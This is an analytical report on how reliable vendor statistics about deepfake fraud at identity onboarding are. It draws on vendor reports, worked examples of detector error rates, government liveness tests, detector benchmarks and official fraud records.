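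Entrust doesn't give a deepfake share for all fraud, but the 2027 edition allows a rough estimate. It reports one case of social engineering (tricking or pressuring a genuine person into helping the fraudster) every eight minutes, or about 66,000 a year, and puts these at 4.06% of "all reports". That implies 1.6 million reports, of which 175,000 deepfakes would be about 11%. Entrust doesn't define "reports", but they may cover only biometric fraud, not document fraud, because the same calculation for 2024 gives 41%, close to the 40% that Crowdfund Insider quotes for biometric fraud. If so, deepfakes' share of biometric fraud has fallen since 2024, and their share of all fraud in 2026 was below 11%. Biometric fraud would also have grown about sixfold in two years, which Entrust never mentions.

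| Vendor and period | Deepfake share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Sumsub, 2024 | 7% | All fraud attempts |
| Sumsub, 2025 | 11% | First-party fraud |
| Entrust, 2025 | about 20% | Biometric fraud attempts |
| Entrust, 2026 | about 11% (derived) | "All reports" |
| Shufti, first half of 2026 | about 12% (derived) | Crypto identity fraud |

Four of the five figures are between 7% and 12%, but each has a different denominator, so their similarity isn't independent confirmation of one underlying figure.

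Veriff's best-known AI figure is a growth rate. Veriff (2025) found digitally presented media 300% more likely than a year earlier to be AI-generated or altered, although AI-powered fraud was still a tiny fraction of the total. Veriff's 2027 edition again mentions a 300% surge, attributed only to "recent data", so this may be the same finding a year later. The new edition also reports that about one in six flagged re-checks of existing drivers at ride-hailing and delivery companies involved an injected camera feed. Veriff suggests that some drivers were renting out their accounts.

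### How much depends on the customers

Vendors' fraud rates for crypto companies differ about tenfold, from 2.2% at Sumsub (for 2025) to 5.8% at Entrust and 22.49% at Shufti. Crypto has the highest rate of any industry in Shufti's and Entrust's data but only matches the average in Sumsub's.

Shufti's broad definition of fraud explains some of the gap. Its total includes 3.84% of requests in which the user failed to prove liveness. Some of these could be genuine users with a poor camera, although Shufti says that it counts only confirmed fraud. Without them, the total is still 18.65%. Altered documents alone account for 10.10%, more than Entrust's rate for all crypto fraud. The rest of the difference is probably because the vendors serve different exchanges, which vary in the countries they serve, the bonuses they offer new users and how much screening they do before the identity check.

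Vendors disagree about which continents have the most fraud. Veriff flagged 5.1% of attempts in Europe and 2.7% in North America. Entrust found document fraud in 1.7% of checks in Europe and 5.7% in the Americas, which also include Latin America. Veriff acknowledges that its regional differences "may mainly reflect differences in customer mix and sample size".

Vendors also report opposite ratios of injection attacks to presentation attacks. In 2022, injection attacks were about five times as common as presentation attacks in the iProov data that ENISA cites, but apparently only a fifth as common in Signicat's VideoID records. Each vendor may have described its own traffic correctly, but neither ratio can represent the whole industry.

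### The case for vendor data

Entrust says its data "may not always mirror wider market patterns", but calls them one of the most comprehensive views of real identity fraud. The second claim is fair because even a large bank sees only its own applicants, few of whom use deepfakes. At one deepfake in 4,000 checks, a lender with 20,000 applicants a year would see about five, too few to tell a trend from chance. Vendors also record failed attempts, while police and regulators mostly learn of fraud that someone has noticed and reported.

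Vendors can also follow fraudsters from one business to another, so they can find patterns that a single business could not. Entrust has identified 53 fraud rings since 2023, four of which attacked several of its customers in different industries. Veriff found that identities first seen on crypto platforms were declined for fraud 9.8% of the time when they later appeared at buy-now-pay-later companies, compared with 3.5% for those companies' users overall.

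Entrust doesn't make clear how many checks its yearly figures are based on, though it advises buyers to ask vendors what fraud samples they tested on, how false positives are distributed and whether they are open about failures. The 2026 edition of its report describes a year of data "covering" more than a billion verifications, while the press release refers to "millions" a year and seems to use the billion as a running total. The 66,000 deepfakes implied by Entrust's later figures would be one in 15,000 checks if it ran a billion in 2025, but one in 450 if it ran 30 million.

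## Detector tests, official records and case reports

A vendor's deepfake count leaves out deepfakes its software and reviewers missed and includes any genuine customers they flagged by mistake. Deepfakes are so rare among all checks that even a tiny error rate can distort the published share.

### How detector errors change the published share

The count depends on the number of checks (N), the true proportion that involve a deepfake (p), the proportion of deepfakes the detector catches, called its sensitivity (s), and its false positive rate (f):

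flagged deepfakes = N × [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose a vendor runs 10 million checks, of which 2,000 involve a deepfake. Its detector catches 80% of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 0.05% of all other sessions. It flags 1,600 real deepfakes and about 5,000 sessions that contain none, so about three quarters of the sessions it flags are false positives. If the vendor also catches 200,000 other fraud attempts, it will report a deepfake share of 3.2% (6,600 ÷ 206,600), when the true share is 1.0% (2,000 ÷ 202,000).

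The vendor can also understate the number of deepfakes. If human reviewers removed every false flag, it would report 1,600 deepfakes, or 0.8% of fraud, because its count would leave out the 400 that got through. The two errors cancel out when the false positive rate, f, is about p × (1 − s), which here is 0.004%, or one session in 25,000. The vendor overstates the number of deepfakes only when f is higher than that.

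| Same 2,000 deepfakes in 10 million checks | Flagged deepfakes | Reported share | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (s = 80%, f = 0.05%) | 6,599 | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Reviewers remove all false flags | 1,600 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| More sensitive setting (s = 95%, f = 0.1%) | 11,898 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Other fraud falls by half | 6,599 | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The last two rows show how a vendor can report growth when fraudsters send no more deepfakes than before. With the more sensitive setting, the count rises by 80%, mostly because of extra false flags. Better detection also raises the count, which doubles from 800 to 1,600 if reviewers remove the false flags and sensitivity rises from 40% to 80%. The deepfake share can also rise without any change in the detector when other fraud falls, as document fraud at Entrust and the overall fraud rate at Sumsub recently have.

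In principle, anyone who knows s and f can work backwards from the flagged proportion (q) to the true one:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

The implied number of deepfakes is very sensitive to the false positive rate, f. With 6,599 flags and a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 0.05% implies 2,000 deepfakes, but a rate of 0.06% implies only about 750. Entrust's motion check has the same problem. If at most one check in 4,000 is flagged as a deepfake, a false positive rate of 0.025% could explain every flag.

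### Government tests of liveness checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested commercial liveness checks at a facility in Maryland. Active checks ask the user to move, while passive checks analyse an ordinary selfie or video. For its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, DHS recruited 660 people and staged more than 1,200 presentation attacks against six active and 15 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, four systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used screens and printouts, but the worst missed 88%.

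Many systems also turned away genuine users. The median active system accepted only 85% of them, and active systems made errors with 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults. The median passive system turned away no genuine users, but the worst accepted only 62%.

DHS ran a follow-up test in 2025 with six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best passive system, from the vendor Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged under 0.5% of genuine users. It was the only passive system to meet the DHS threshold for missed attacks. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of genuine users. Another active system missed no attacks but wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine users.

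Lighting and phones greatly affect false positives. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on 634 volunteers for DHS. The vendors had set their systems to wrongly flag 1% of genuine users. Staff guided the volunteers in the office-light and low-light conditions. In the third, an app took the selfie automatically, as in real onboarding.

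| | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users wrongly flagged, average | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| Genuine users wrongly flagged, median | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Systems below 3% on all three phones | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

In low light, one system wrongly flagged 66% of volunteers using an iPhone 14 but only 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. A vendor's false positives could therefore rise if it gains customers in a country where people use different phones. Howard and colleagues also warn that companies may loosen an unreliable system to avoid turning customers away, which would let more attacks through.

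These error rates are far above the levels in the worked example. Even a 0.5% rate would produce 50,000 false flags in 10 million checks, 25 times the number of deepfakes. But this doesn't show that most of the deepfakes in published counts are false flags. Howard and colleagues counted a system's failure to respond as an error, whereas a real customer can usually try again and a vendor may not record one failed selfie as fraud. The tests are also too small to measure the rates that matter here. A system that made no errors with 634 people could still wrongly flag as many as one genuine user in 200.

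In a larger test, NIST evaluated 82 passive algorithms, mainly on still images (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). The data included about 20,000 attacks of nine types and 21,000 genuine presentations, according to a press release on GuruFocus from Aware, one of the vendors tested. The best algorithms caught most attacks, and combining several algorithms improved the results (Biometric Update, *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*). Performance depended on the type of attack. One vendor's algorithm missed almost no printed photos or screen replays (Biometric Update, *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test*). But in the test with realistic silicone masks, only three algorithms wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users (Biometric Update, *Alice gets high scores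 for PAD face biometric ID verification*).

Both agencies tested presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Facephi touts ‘exceptional results’ on RIVTD face liveness detection test* lists paper masks, printouts and screens among the materials in the first DHS test. A bank therefore can't use the results to determine how many injected deepfakes its vendor would catch. The main technical standards also treat presentation and injection attacks separately. ISO/IEC 30107 is the international standard for detecting presentation attacks, and the newer European specification CEN/TS 18099 covers the detection of injection attacks. A system could do well under both and still produce an unreliable deepfake share, because it might stop an injected video without being able to distinguish a deepfake from a stolen recording.

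Errors in other parts of the identity check also affect the deepfake share, because they change its denominator. In 2025, DHS tested seven systems that inspect identity documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that several performed very badly and none was robust. If the 200,000 other fraud attempts in the worked example were only half the actual number, the true deepfake share would be 0.5% instead of 1.0%.

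### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar material

Academic researchers have tested deepfake detectors directly, but seldom on material from identity checks. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors, five of them commercial products, on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen to be difficult. Some of the fakes were face-swapped selfies, the kind most relevant to onboarding.

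| Commercial detector | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Fake scored above real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 14% | 98% |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 10% | 89% |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0% | 92% |
| Hive | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0% | 70% |

The last column gives the AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%. TruthScan and Hive did well on this measure but still let about two thirds of the fakes pass, because few fakes scored above the cut-off of 0.5 that the researchers applied to every detector. A lower cut-off would have caught many more. An identity vendor that lowers its own cut-off could report a surge in deepfakes without any change in its software's ability to recognise them.

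With only 21 real images, the false positive rates are very rough. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true rate as high as 13%.

Sensitivity also depends heavily on the test material. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested some of the same companies' products on political images and videos from social media. Hive caught about 81% of the fake images there, compared with 30% in the later test. Reality Defender caught about 94%, compared with 84%. (These figures treat the paper's "false acceptance rate" as the proportion of fakes passed as real. The paper sometimes describes it the other way round, but a model that called everything fake scored zero.)

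Lin and colleagues also tested a detector from Incode that is designed mainly for identity verification. It missed 2.6% of fake images and 10.5% of fake videos. Its accuracy on video was 77%, lower than the 82% a program would get by calling every video fake. This comparison is slightly unfair to Incode, because its tool rejects files without a large enough face and so was scored on fewer videos. The test also used political clips, which are very different from selfies taken for a bank.

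*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) reports the test closest to identity verification. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the vendor Sumsub, generated more than 500,000 face-swapped images and used them to test six open-source detectors. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60% on AUC and the worst scored 50%, although all had scored almost perfectly on older test sets. Sumsub sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this result, but Pirogov and Artemev published their code and data so that others can check it. The result doesn't show how well commercial detectors would do on the same images.

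The results may be poor partly because researchers have concentrated on a different problem. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 13 widely cited deepfake benchmarks and found that ten focus on videos of public figures and none covers live or streaming video.

Vendors' own tests don't fill the gap. Entrust's *Detecting fraud in the age of AI* (2025) reports that the company's software accepted no fraudulent documents in a test on a public dataset of 835,834 synthetic documents. It doesn't give the proportion of genuine documents that the software rejected, and a system that rejected everything would get the same result. Entrust notes that the dataset contains only four types of attack, while its own laboratory has reproduced more than 100. It also acknowledges that the industry has no standard test set and that vendors' performance figures often "function more as marketing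 plays".

### What official records count

An alert from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, is the official source that deals most directly with account opening. FinCEN (2024) reported that, since 2023, banks and other financial institutions had filed more suspicious activity reports describing suspected deepfakes. Many of the schemes involved altered or AI-generated identity documents. Some criminals had opened accounts and used them to receive and launder money from other frauds.

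The alert is good evidence that deepfakes sometimes get through identity checks. Institutions often found the fakes only when they re-examined a customer's account-opening documents, sometimes after suspicious payments. A vendor's count leaves out these missed deepfakes unless the institution tells the vendor and the vendor corrects its records.

FinCEN doesn't quantify the increase, but it asked institutions to add a standard key term to future reports, which would allow it to count them. That count wouldn't be comparable with Signicat's 6.5%, because FinCEN's definition of deepfakes covers documents, audio and text as well as faces, and the key term also applies to scams against existing customers. Institutions also report suspicions, which may turn out to be wrong, and an alert listing what to look for may itself increase the number of reports.

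The FBI's Internet Crime Report for 2025 was the first to include a total for AI-related scams, with 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI mentions fake identification documents as one use of AI, alongside cloned voices and false social media profiles. The total covers any complaint that "contained references to artificial intelligence", according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it can't be used to work out how many deepfakes fraudsters used at account opening.

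Investment scams account for $632 million of the losses, or 71%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI thinks the AI total may be too low, which is plausible because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. The total is also far below the roughly 175,000 deepfakes a year implied by Entrust's latest frequency, as expected, because few people would complain to the FBI about an attempt that a vendor had blocked.

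Some official databases repeat vendors' figures. *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is based on Onfido's claim of a 31-fold rise in deepfakes. The monitor classifies the claim as an incident that caused "significant financial and identity-related harm", although Onfido had reported a growth rate in attempts. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and warns that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The entry therefore provides no independent support for Onfido's figure.

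### The Arup case

The best-known deepfake fraud against a single company took place in 2024 at the engineering firm Arup. According to Raza, a finance employee approved a payment of $25 million after joining a video call on which all the other people were deepfakes. The case shows that deepfakes can persuade an employee to make a very large payment, and it links a particular deception to a known loss.

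But the call had nothing to do with onboarding. The fraudsters were imitating the employee's colleagues, so they didn't have to match a passport photo or pass a liveness check, and no identity vendor would have recorded it as a fraud attempt. Entrust nevertheless cites the $25 million loss in the same article as its finding that one in five biometric fraud attempts involves a deepfake. A reader could easily take the loss as an example of the fraud Entrust counts.

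Even a well-documented case of deepfake fraud at account opening would show only that one attempt had succeeded. To estimate a success rate, an investigator would also need to know how many similar attempts had failed, and companies have little reason to publicise those.
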